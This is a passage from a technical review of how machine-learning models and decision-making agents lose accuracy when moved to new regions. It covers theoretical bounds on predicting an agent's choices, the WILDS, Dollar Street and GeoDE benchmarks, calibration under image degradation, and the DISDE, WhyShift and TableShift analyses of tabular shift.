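\min \Delta_{0>1} &= 0.2 - (0.4 + 0.6) = -0.8
\end{aligned}
$$

An observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the first number were positive, and treatment 1 only if the second were positive. Both are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

This matters for patients because the true environment could be any of the models that fit the data. Suppose model A is true and the AI has model B. It would give everyone treatment 0 with an expected recovery rate of 80%, and only 20% would recover. When an observer can rule out a decision, on the other hand, that decision really is worse than some alternative. (If the AI had no information about the second drug, its choice would be easy to predict. It would stay with treatment 1, and anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients would recover.)

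### How common the new condition has to be

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this calculation. An observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative has a worst case that beats the decision's best case. Everything depends on how often the new condition already occurred in training, since only those cases are informative. Let *p* be their share, and let *s*₁ and *s*₀ be the success rates of the two treatments among them. If the treatments do not affect blood pressure, the observer can rule out treatment 0 when

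$$p\,s_1 > p\,s_0 + (1-p), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s_1 - s_0 > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the example *s*₁ − *s*₀ is 0.5, so more than two thirds of the training patients would need to have had good blood pressure. Since a difference between success rates cannot exceed 1, an observer can never rule anything out using a condition that held in half the training cases or fewer, however much better one treatment worked. This requirement is hard to meet when a system moves to a new region, because the conditions that cause concern are usually those that were rare in the original region.

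### What tightens and loosens the bounds

Observations from more environments help predict an agent's choices elsewhere. If the agent is also grounded in environments where somebody has already fixed some of the conditions that will change, the bounds on those choices are at least as tight as before and often tighter.

Causal assumptions can help more. If no hidden factor influenced both blood pressure and recovery, patients given good blood pressure would recover at the same rate as patients who already had it. Treatment 1 would then cure everyone and treatment 0 would cure half, so we could predict the AI's choice with certainty. Bellot and colleagues weaken the assumption so that it need only hold among patients who share some recorded characteristic, and prove that it still tightens the bounds. An observer who knows the assumption is true can use it only if the agent's model satisfies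 it too.

Most realistic complications make prediction harder:

| What the observer knows or assumes | Lowest gap, 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The basic example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Only that 90% of new patients will have the blood pressure that 40% had in training | −0.55 | −1 |
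| Only that blood pressure will change somehow | −1 | −1 |

(The second row comes from random sampling, which can miss the extremes. The exact minima are −0.6 and −0.9.)

The last row follows from a theorem that holds for any training data. If the agent has the information that some mechanism will differ, but not how, an observer can never rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues give the example of patient demographics that change from one hospital to another, which is a very common difference between regions. In the row above, data on the new population improve the bound for one of the two gaps, but not enough to exclude a treatment.

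### Perceived fairness and harm

The team also asks whether an observer can tell from an agent's behaviour if a decision is fair according to the agent's own model. They call a decision fair to a person if its expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex. If 60% of one group benefit from a decision, the agent's model could imply that switching groups would change this figure by anything from −60 to +40 percentage points. The range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so an observer can never establish that a decision is unfair, or even nearly fair, according to the agent's model.

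Behaviour does constrain perceived harm. The paper defines this as the probability that a patient would have recovered under a default treatment but does not under the chosen one. Its printed formula appears to contain an error, because it gives a harm of 1 when both treatments always work, while the definition gives 0. Under the definition, harm is at least the default's success rate minus the chosen treatment's, and at most the smaller of the default's success rate and the chosen treatment's failure rate. In the training environment above, the harm of choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore between 0 and 40%.

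### Robust agents learn causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved a theorem, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, that seems to support the opposite conclusion. An agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. They show that any agent with low regret across a large enough set of known changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model's error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and vanishes as regret goes to zero. The model may omit weak causal links.

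The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices by mixing changes in different proportions and finding where the choice flips. In the blood-pressure example, the AI might have to pick one treatment for a hospital where a share *q* of patients take the second drug. Without the drug, treatment 1 leads by 0.2. In model B it trails by 0.4 with the drug, so its overall lead is 0.2(1 − *q*) − 0.4*q*, which reaches zero when *q* is one third. An observer who sees the AI switch treatments at that point, which it would never do in model A, can calculate the −0.4.

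The two results are compatible because the observer has different evidence in each. Richens and Everitt's observer sees what the agent would do under a very wide range of changes, while Bellot and colleagues' observer has watched it in only one environment. An agent may well have an accurate causal model that nobody can reconstruct from its behaviour in that one environment. It may also be grounded there without being robust elsewhere, in which case Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem does not apply to it.

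That theorem can't serve as a forecasting method either, because it assumes low regret under all the changes in question, and a developer who had verified this for the target region would no longer need a forecast. It is more useful in reverse. If the available data cannot determine the causal relations, no training method can guarantee low regret under every such change. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that must cope with both covariate shift and label shift. To adapt correctly, it must correctly encode whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Source data cannot determine this without further assumptions, although unlabelled data from the target regions can in principle.

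Unlike Bellot and colleagues' observer, a developer can give the agent hypothetical cases before release and record its choices. If the agent responds to a description as it would to the real situation, this shows what it would do, but not whether its choice would be right. Bellot and colleagues mention asking a language model how it would act, but caution that its answer may not match its later behaviour.

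### Do these assumptions fit language-model agents?

Bellot and colleagues concede that they assume a rationality and consistency that some systems may lack. Their framework also leaves out feedback over time and agents trained never to take certain actions, whatever the expected utility. Developers do train chatbots to refuse some requests. A general-purpose assistant also does not usually maximise one measured outcome, and an observer can learn nothing from the bounds without some known relation between the measured utility and the one the agent pursues.

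In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) avoid the rationality assumption, arguing that current agents do not satisfy the usual axioms. They require only that the agent's chance of success be close to the best possible for every goal with up to *n* successive steps. From such an agent's choices, they can recover the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For example, an agent with the best possible success rate on all goals of up to 51 steps must encode a 50% transition probability to within 10 percentage points. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

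Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average as long as average performance on long goals was good. This is encouraging for imperfect agents, but the environment was tiny and never changed. They also show that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Handling many different tasks in its home region therefore doesn't show that an assistant has the causal knowledge it would need in a new one.

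Later work has relaxed other conditions. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only decisions that do not influence the outcome by changing the environment, which excludes most of what agents do over several steps. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the outcome in this way. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches similar conclusions assuming low average regret instead of low worst-case regret, and allows for agents that choose partly at random, as language models often do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* also drops the assumption that the agent is told which environment it is in, so the agent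 has to work that out from experience, as a system deployed in an unfamiliar hospital usually must.

Whether language models have world models depends partly on how the term is defined, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Richens and Everitt cite an experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in training. This is good evidence that the language model had a world model, but the world it modelled was small and fully specified, unlike a hospital or a country.

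If an agent only roughly maximises expected utility, an observer can rule out even fewer of its decisions. The pessimistic half of Bellot and colleagues' result is therefore the more robust half. It is also consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' kidney-injury models, which diverged only on altered records.

But the bounds cover every model that fits the data, however contrived, and Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that they don't assign probabilities to these models. Training may produce some of the models far more often than others, so a forecast can be right most of the time even without a guarantee. Only tests on real systems in real places can show how often such forecasts are right.

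## Benchmarks that hold out countries, hospitals and cameras

The easiest way to run such a test is to use existing data. Researchers gather records from many hospitals, countries or cameras, train a model on the records from some of them, and test it on the records from the others. If they publish the data with this split fixed, it becomes a benchmark, and other teams can compare their results directly.

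*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets of this kind, five of which involve places. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals in the Netherlands, and the model has to detect tumour tissue. iWildCam has photos from 323 automatic wildlife cameras in several countries, and the model has to name the species. In GlobalWheat, the model has to find wheat heads in overhead photos of fields. PovertyMap and FMoW (Functional Map of the World) both use satellite images, the first to estimate the wealth of African villages and the second to recognise how people use a building or piece of land.

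The WILDS team set three conditions for including a dataset. The shift had to lower the performance of standard models substantially and resemble one that occurs in real use, and the training data had to come from several domains so that a good method could in principle learn what stays the same between them. Because of the first condition, WILDS contains only shifts already known to cause failures, so it is limited as evidence about a typical move to a new region.

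### Measuring a gap fairly

Comparing a model's scores on fresh data from the places where it trained with its scores on data from new places may not isolate the effect of the move. Koh and colleagues argue that the new places may simply be harder. Where farmers plant wheat more densely, for example, the heads overlap and any model will miss more of them, wherever its training photos came from.

They therefore prefer to keep the test data fixed and vary the training data. Write $A_S(h)$ and $A_T(h)$ for the accuracy of a model $h$ in the source and target regions. Let $h_S$ be a model trained only on source data and $h_M$ one trained on a mixture of source and target data. Then

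$$\text{simple gap} = A_S(h_S) - A_T(h_S), \qquad \text{fair gap} = A_T(h_M) - A_T(h_S)$$

The official GlobalWheat model was trained on photos from five European countries and tested on photos from North America and Australia. Its accuracy was 77.1% on new European photos and 51.2% on the test photos, a simple gap of 25.9 points. For the fair comparison, the team replaced some of the European training photos with half of the test photos, then tested both models on the other half. The mixed model reached 63.3% and the European model 49.6%, so the fair gap was 13.7 points. The other 12.2 points of the simple gap were not due to where the training photos came from.

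The fair gap may be slightly too small, because the mixed model has to fit both regions. Training a second model only on target data would avoid this, but it would need as many labelled target examples as source examples, and no WILDS dataset has enough.

These are the headline results for ordinary training, from 2021:

| Dataset | Held out from training | Score | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Same test data for both? |
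|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | One hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | No |
| iWildCam | 48 cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
| GlobalWheat | North America and Australia | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% | Yes |
| FMoW | The years 2016–2018 | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | Yes |
| PovertyMap | Several African countries | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |

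(One other WILDS dataset, of cell images from different laboratory batches, also has a fair comparison.)

For iWildCam, the team divided the cameras at random, so the held-out ones should be about as hard as the rest, though they suggest checking this. Camelyon17 has only ten slides from each hospital, too few to use half for training, so the team moved one slide from the test hospital into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The slides from that hospital were therefore not impossibly hard, and much of the original loss in accuracy came from not training the model on similar slides.

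### What the headline figures hide

FMoW's headline figure is accuracy in the worst-performing region, but the benchmark does not hold out any region. Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania all appear in the training images, which end in 2013. On new locations photographed in that same period, the model classified 69.1% of African images correctly, compared with 58% to 61% in Asia, Europe and the Americas. On images from 2016 to 2018, its accuracy fell to 32.3% in Africa but was between 55% and 59% everywhere else. A developer who had compared the regions in 2013 would have expected Africa to be one of the safer ones. The amount of training data did not predict later accuracy either, since Oceania had the fewest training images and the highest accuracy on the later images. Koh and colleagues suspect that Africa's different mix of building types partly explains the drop.

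In PovertyMap, moving to new countries weakened wealth predictions more among rural places than overall. Across all villages and towns in the new countries, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.78, against 0.83 for a model trained on data from every country. Among rural places only, it was 0.46 against 0.60. Towns are richer than the countryside, so a model can get a high overall correlation just by telling the two apart. An aid agency using the model to choose between villages in a new country would lose much more than the overall figure suggests.

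The choice of score matters just as much for iWildCam. Macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, fell by 16 points, while the share of photos classified correctly fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Common animals and empty frames dominate the second figure, so the model evidently got worse mainly on rare species.

The Camelyon17 figure depends on which hospital the team held out, and they chose the one whose images looked most distinctive. Accuracy was 84.9% at another hospital that had supplied no training data, but the team had used labels from there to decide when to stop training, which inflates the result. A replication in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) didn't use either hospital to decide when to stop. Its accuracy was 96.6% on images from the training hospitals, 78.7% at the second hospital and 67.3% at the distinctive one. Accuracy at the distinctive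 hospital also varied with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the ten copies that Koh and colleagues trained.

### Training methods meant to close the gap

By 2020, researchers had proposed many training methods for this problem. Koh and colleagues compared three of them with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over the training data. CORAL penalises a network if the averages or correlations of its internal features differ between domains. The other two are the methods from the coloured-digit experiment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for stable features, and group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains for the worst domain.

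| Dataset | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Apart from CORAL's small lead on iWildCam, none of the three methods beat ordinary training on the datasets that involve places. CORAL and IRM each add a penalty whose strength can be adjusted, and on Camelyon17, FMoW and PovertyMap both performed best with the weakest penalty the team tried.

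The clear exception is CivilComments, where the model has to spot toxic online comments and the score is its lowest accuracy across several groups, such as comments that mention Black or Muslim people. Group DRO improved on ordinary training by 14 points. Those groups made up a small part of the training data, so giving them more weight helped, which a developer can't do for a hospital that has supplied no data.

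Unlabelled data from the target region is often easy to get. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. It tested methods that make features look alike across domains, train a model on its own guesses about the unlabelled examples, or pretrain a network on those examples. Many of these methods did no better than ordinary training on the labelled data alone. The only clear successes were on Camelyon17, which now had about 600,000 unlabelled images from the test hospital, and on FMoW. The successful methods relied heavily on training with altered copies of images, a technique that is much less developed for text or molecules.

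### Moves that WILDS left out

In an appendix, Koh and colleagues report several shifts that they rejected because performance fell too little. For one of these, they used a large driving dataset called BDD100K to train a model on photos taken from cars in New York. The model had to recognise whether each of nine kinds of object, such as buses, bicycles and traffic lights, was present. Its accuracy was 87.9% on new photos from New York and 86.9% on photos from California. In a separate test, a model trained on a mixture of day and night photos did slightly better on the night ones alone.

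Other researchers had found substantial drops in performance on the same driving data when a model had to draw a box around each object or outline it. Koh and colleagues suggest that the task explains the difference, since it is easier to notice that tail lights are present than to draw an accurate box around a car at night. So a change of conditions can cause one behaviour to fail but not another, even on the same photos.

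The other geographic case uses records of people whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The model predicted from the officer's form whether the person had one. Koh and colleagues oppose the stop-and-frisk policy and used the records only as a realistic example. They set the threshold so the model would find 60% of all weapons in the city. Of the people it flagged in Manhattan, 22.4% had a weapon, but in the Bronx only 7.5% did.

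A second model trained only on stops in the Bronx did no better there, at 7.4%, so the first model's poor result does not appear to be a regional failure. The officer's form apparently records too little to predict who in the Bronx is armed, and Koh and colleagues suggest that biased policing may have made the records noisier. A developer who saw only the gap between boroughs would have collected more local records, which would not have helped. The test does not show how a model trained without any Bronx data would have done.

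WILDS also rejected some shifts in Amazon reviews, where a model trained on reviews up to 2013 lost at most 1.1 points on any later year compared with one trained on recent reviews. The rejected shifts are not a random sample either, so nobody can calculate from WILDS how often a move does harm. The gaps in the table show how large a loss can be when there is one, but they probably overestimate the loss from an arbitrary move.

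The third condition for inclusion has the opposite effect, because it requires the training data to offer some way to solve the problem and so excludes shifts that no method could handle. The team mentions that many changes in medicine alter the relation between input and outcome, for instance when doctors start performing a procedure differently, and that training data may not contain enough information to handle such changes. WILDS may therefore contain too few of the conditional shifts that can do the most harm in a new hospital.

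### Household objects by country and income

Object recognition datasets cover far more countries than most WILDS datasets. Dollar Street pairs photos of household objects with each household's income. According to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), these incomes range from about $27 to $19,671 a month, adjusted for local prices. GeoDE has about 62,000 photos of 40 kinds of object, supplied on request by people in six regions of the world. Geo-YFCC has more than 1.1 million examples from 62 countries, taken from the photo site Flickr.

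Modern models score much higher on GeoDE than on Dollar Street. *SigLIP 2* (2025) tested a family of models trained to match images with text, without training them on either dataset. The best model recognised 94.9% of the objects in GeoDE but only 55.2% in Dollar Street. Dollar Street has more categories, and it often labels objects by what people use them for. For example, one photo labelled "bed" shows a straw mat, so a model that answers "mat" is marked wrong even though it recognised the object. Both datasets cover the world, so the difference in scores is not a gap between regions.

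Comparisons between rich and poor households within Dollar Street are more informative. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) cites evidence that CLIP, an earlier image-and-text model, does worse as household income falls. Better models have not removed the difference, and SigLIP 2 only slightly reduced the largest gap between income levels. *STAMP* (2026) found that models which do better overall improve for every income group but gain more percentage points on richer households. It also found that ranking models by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photos, gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on Dollar Street (a rank correlation of 0.90). The ImageNet ranking can help a developer choose a model, but it does not show how much accuracy that model will lose in poor homes.

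More data of the same kind has not helped much either. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), the largest model misidentified 50.0% of Dollar Street objects when trained on the smallest dataset and 47.4% when trained on the largest.

None of these comparisons keeps the test photos fixed while varying the training data, so they cannot show whether a model fails because the objects are unfamiliar or because the photos are hard for other reasons, such as poor lighting. *GeoDE* (2023) comes closer by adding photos from one region at a time to a model's training data. Accuracy in Europe rose whichever region the added photos came from, but it rose more in the region that supplied them. At least part of a region's loss in accuracy therefore comes from a lack of training data from that region.

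Zhang and colleagues made a fair comparison for many pairs of countries by training one model on images from each country, testing both on images from the target country, and expressing the difference as a percentage of the local model's accuracy. They did this for Geo-YFCC, for 19 countries in GeoDE and for 25 in FMoW. Their measure of the distance between countries correlated well with these losses on Geo-YFCC (rank correlation about 0.7) but poorly on GeoDE (about 0.34).

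### Foundation models

Most developers now adapt a foundation model, which has already been trained on a large and varied collection of data, rather than train an image model from scratch as the WILDS team did for Camelyon17. The foundation model's training data may include images from the target region before the developer has collected any, so the 2021 gaps may not apply to the adapted model.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP scores consistently low on iWildCam and FMoW without further training, and improves substantially after fine-tuning on each benchmark's own training data. Some fine-tuning methods raised in-distribution scores strongly but brought smaller improvements on new cameras or in FMoW's worst region. The paper's proposed method limits this problem and had the best out-of-distribution results on both datasets.

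*Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) compared 15 foundation models on 15 public datasets from 12 countries or regions. For each task, it trained a small classifier on top of the unchanged foundation model using one source dataset, then tested it on others. The two strongest models overall had learned from mammograms and text together, but DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, was competitive. Further pretraining on a single mammography dataset did not improve results on outside data, which suggests that more images of the right organ are not enough if they all come from the same source.

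A newer model's results can also show how much of an old performance gap arose because one test group was harder. *WildIng* (2026) tested a wildlife model of the same name on Terra Incognita, a set of camera photos from the American Southwest. The original benchmark has two groups of test photos, one from cameras that also supplied training data and one from new cameras. Both groups of cameras were unfamiliar to WildIng, which had been adapted on African wildlife photos. It identified 50.06% of the animals in the first group and 39.96% in the second. The second group must be harder for WildIng for some reason other than unfamiliar cameras, such as a different mix of animals, and the same may be true of other models that show a gap there.

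All of these scores measure how often a model is right. A user in a new region also needs to know whether the model's confidence estimates are still reliable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers that introduce foundation models for satellite and aerial images and found that none reports calibration.

The study measured calibration in 16 pretrained image models, some trained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photos. On clean images, both kinds were equally well calibrated. In the two datasets where every model received the same colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.02 for both. With heavy simulated cloud, the gap rose to 0.25 for the models trained on ordinary photos and 0.44 for the satellite models. The best model on clean images was often not the best on degraded ones.

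A well-calibrated model could decline to answer when it is unsure. Under the heaviest cloud, the models' average accuracy fell to 15%, but their confidence stayed so high that they would have declined almost nothing. Lehmann and colleagues tried rescaling the confidence and averaging several models, but neither fixed the problem. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

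These tests altered images of the same places and did not include new regions, which Lehmann and colleagues describe as a more distant kind of shift. The models' calibration in unfamiliar countries therefore remains largely unmeasured. But if their confidence is unreliable when clouds cover a familiar landscape, developers have little reason to rely on it to reveal failures in a new region.

### From the benchmark to another region

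A developer may want to use a benchmark gap to forecast the gap in a region the benchmark does not cover. How well this could work depends on how much the gap varies between the regions it does cover. GlobalWheat shows this variation best, because Koh and colleagues report the fair gap separately for 21 sets of test photos, each from one place, time and camera. The gaps average 13.7 points but range from 1.2 at Saskatoon in Canada to 31.0 at Maricopa in Arizona. Only eight of the 21 are within five points of the average.

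Knowing where the photos were taken does not narrow the range of gaps much. The four sets from Manhattan, Kansas, all have gaps of 20 to 24 points, so the gap in one would have predicted the gap in the next. But the gaps in the nine sets from Gatton, Australia, range from 2 to 22 points. Part of this variation arises because some of the sets have fewer than a dozen test photos, but larger sets also differ. The gap was 3.9 points for 15 photos from October 2015 and 22.1 points for 53 photos from September 2020.

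Camelyon17 has only two held-out hospitals, and the 2026 replication lost 18 points at one and 29 at the other. Both hospitals are in the same country as those that supplied the training data. A forecast for a hospital in Vietnam would have to extrapolate from these two figures, even though that hospital probably differs from the training hospitals in many more ways.

A gap is more useful when developers know its cause. For Camelyon17, earlier research had traced most of the variation between hospitals to the dyes laboratories use to stain tissue, and on a related dataset, training with artificially varied colours could close the gap. A developer can therefore look at a few slides from a new hospital, without any diagnoses, and check whether their colours are outside the range the model has learned to handle. For GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues could rule out the plants' growth stage as the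 main cause, but beyond an effect of location, they could not tell which factors mattered most. The average gap of 13.7 points is a reason to be cautious about using a wheat model on another continent, but developers still don't know what to check at a new farm.

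## Which kind of shift lowers accuracy, and whether causal features help

A developer who knows why a model lost accuracy in one region can check for the same cause in the next. Cai and colleagues devised DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which divides the loss in accuracy between covariate shift and conditional shift. The full calculation needs labelled data from the target region, so it is mainly useful for studying failures that have already happened. But with enough of these studies, developers can learn which kind of shift to expect.

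### How DISDE works

To measure the effect of a change in P(*y*|*x*), one has to compare a model's errors on the same inputs in both regions, and some inputs may occur in only one of them. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared mix of inputs, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If P(*x*) and P\*(*x*) are the source and target mixes, the shared mix is

$$\bar P(x) \propto \frac{P(x)\,P^*(x)}{P(x)+P^*(x)}$$

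Neither region supplies a sample from this mix, but reweighted records can imitate one:

1. Pool the inputs from both regions and train a second classifier to estimate which region each came from.
2. Weight each source record by the estimated probability that it came from the target region, and each target record by the estimated probability that it came from the source region. (If one region supplied more records, the weights need a correction.)
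3. Calculate the model's average error on the source records, the reweighted source records, the reweighted target records and the target records.
4. Subtract each average from the next.

Suppose the source region is 80% young and 20% old, and the target region is 20% young and 80% old. The model's error rate is 10% for the young and 30% for the old in the source region, and 20% and 40% in the target region. The shared mix is half young and half old.

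| Average error | | Increase | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source region | 14% | | |
| Shared mix, source error rates | 20% | 6 points | More of the familiar cases that the model finds hard |
| Shared mix, target error rates | 30% | 10 points | Conditional shift |
| Target region | 36% | 6 points | Cases much more common in the target region than in the source |

Both 6-point increases are effects of covariate shift. Cai and colleagues caution that the division between those two can be somewhat arbitrary.

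### An employment model without education

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that uses US census records to predict whether a person has a job. They trained it in West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, and tested it in Maryland, where it was 61% accurate. They had deliberately left out each person's education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland.

Leaving out a variable can create a conditional shift even if that variable has the same effect in both places. Suppose that in both West Virginia and Maryland, 80% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates of a certain age have jobs. If 20% of people that age are graduates in West Virginia and 40% are in Maryland, then 56% have jobs in West Virginia and 62% in Maryland. For a model whose only input is age, the same input therefore goes with a different probability of having a job in each state. If education is added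 as an input, the probabilities are the same in both states, and the only remaining difference is Maryland's larger share of graduates, which is a covariate shift.

DISDE correctly attributed most of the loss in Maryland to conditional shift. The table also shows the team's other tests, with losses in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model and move | Familiar hard cases | Conditional shift | New cases |
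|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, only people up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Employment, too many people up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

When the team added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, it reached 70% accuracy in Maryland. This was easier than surveying Maryland, but the team knew which variable was missing because they had removed it. An analyst facing a real failure would see only the 6.3-point drop and have to guess the cause.

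The age experiments show that the terms are an imperfect guide to the remedy. When young people were merely overrepresented, the largest term was for new cases, which would normally suggest collecting more data. But reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The satellite images come from FMoW, where the move is mainly from earlier to later years, though the mix of world regions also changes. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which uses unlabelled target images to learn internal features that look alike in source and target. They applied DISDE to these features instead of the pixels. As intended, DANN reduced the two covariate terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, but a conditional shift of 5.3 points appeared and accuracy on the later images did not improve. Forcing the two sets of images to look alike had apparently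 led the network to give the same features to images with different labels. So whether a move involves conditional shift depends partly on what the model extracts from its inputs, and two models can fail in the same place for different reasons.

Before release, a developer with unlabelled target data can calculate only the term for familiar hard cases, because it uses just the source errors and the second classifier, which needs no outcomes. With ordinary training, this term made up between 1% and 38% of the total loss in these tests, and 9% in the move to Maryland. The second classifier can also show that many target inputs are new, as it did for age, but not how badly the model will do on them.

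### Conditional shift in tables

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used DISDE to find which kind of shift usually lowers accuracy in tabular data (records with one row per case and one column per variable). Their testbed, WhyShift, used five datasets. Three cover Americans' incomes, house moves and public health insurance, and the other two cover road accidents and taxi rides. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations. The next table gives the results for gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data.

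| Prediction | Move | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Income above $50,000 | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
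| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Conditional shift caused most of the accuracy loss in every move between places. It caused little of the loss between 2010 and 2017, and none in the shift between age groups that the team created by resampling Californians.

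Conditional shift was usually the main cause of a large loss in accuracy, but the paper gives more than one figure for how often. According to its introduction, conditional shift was the main cause in 80% of 169 source-target pairs that lost more than 8 points. A later passage says it explained over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of the loss in 70.2%. Neither of these later percentages is possible with 169 pairs, but 41 and 33 pairs out of 47 would give them exactly. There were 169 natural pairs in total, whether or not accuracy fell: 50 targets in each of three census tasks, 13 for accidents, 3 for taxis and 3 for other years. So probably only about 47 pairs lost more than 8 points, and conditional shift was the main cause in 70% to 87% of those, depending on the definition.

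Liu and colleagues also found that the 22 methods ranked differently from one move to another. Methods designed for fairness or for unbalanced data did about as well as the ordinary boosted trees they were built on.

Conditional shift may be common in tables because they contain only the variables that somebody recorded. People usually label a photo by looking only at the photo, so it contains nearly everything that determines the label. The lecture slides *Week 2* (2025) illustrate the problem with the average rent of a one-bedroom flat, which is $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. A record that omits the city would look the same for both. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation and tries to fill the gap by adding written information about the target region to each record. It sets up 7,650 tests, each a move from one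 place to another.

The ordinary FMoW model fits this account, since it showed no conditional shift. But the account should hold less well for images whose labels depend on something outside the picture, such as a scan used to predict who will fall ill later. Labels can also depend on local custom, as with the straw mat that Dollar Street labels a bed.

If the explanation is right, unlabelled data from the new region is more useful for predicting failures on photos than on tables. Developers can see that new photos look different from the old ones without labelling them. But a table from Puerto Rico may look much like one from California even when people with similar recorded characteristics have different incomes in the two places.

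### Finding the missing variable

Liu and colleagues investigated the Puerto Rico case further, using 20,000 labelled records from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico. They trained a separate income model for each place on the shared mix of inputs, then used a small decision tree to find the people on whom the two models disagreed most. These were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. The team suspected that language was the reason, because these jobs require a lot of communication and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish. The dataset left out how well each person spoke English, although the Census Bureau had recorded it. Adding this information cut the loss in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

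The same variable, language, made no significant difference in South Dakota. The variable that matters depends on the pair of regions, so developers can't compile a standard list that will make a model portable. The decision tree also needed thousands of labels from the target region. However, someone who knew Puerto Rico might have thought of language without any labels, and developers can ask such a person before release.

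If the missing variable is not in any database, developers can still use the tree to choose which records to label. Adding 250 labelled records from the group it identified improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 chosen at random.

### Smaller losses in TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) found much smaller losses between regions of the United States. Three of its 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks test models on a region held out of training. On these, the best ordinary tree model lost 1.3 points when predicting income, 2.4 for food stamps and 2.6 for voting, the last with a standard error of 1.6. Other kinds of shift caused larger losses. A model that predicts whether pupils will answer their next question correctly lost 34 points at new schools.

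The two benchmarks' results are compatible. TableShift's regional tasks had training data from several regions, whereas WhyShift's income model was trained only on data from California. Liu and colleagues also selected the WhyShift moves in the table above to show a wide range of conditional shifts. A developer with data from many parts of a country can reasonably expect to lose less accuracy in another part than a developer with data from a single state.

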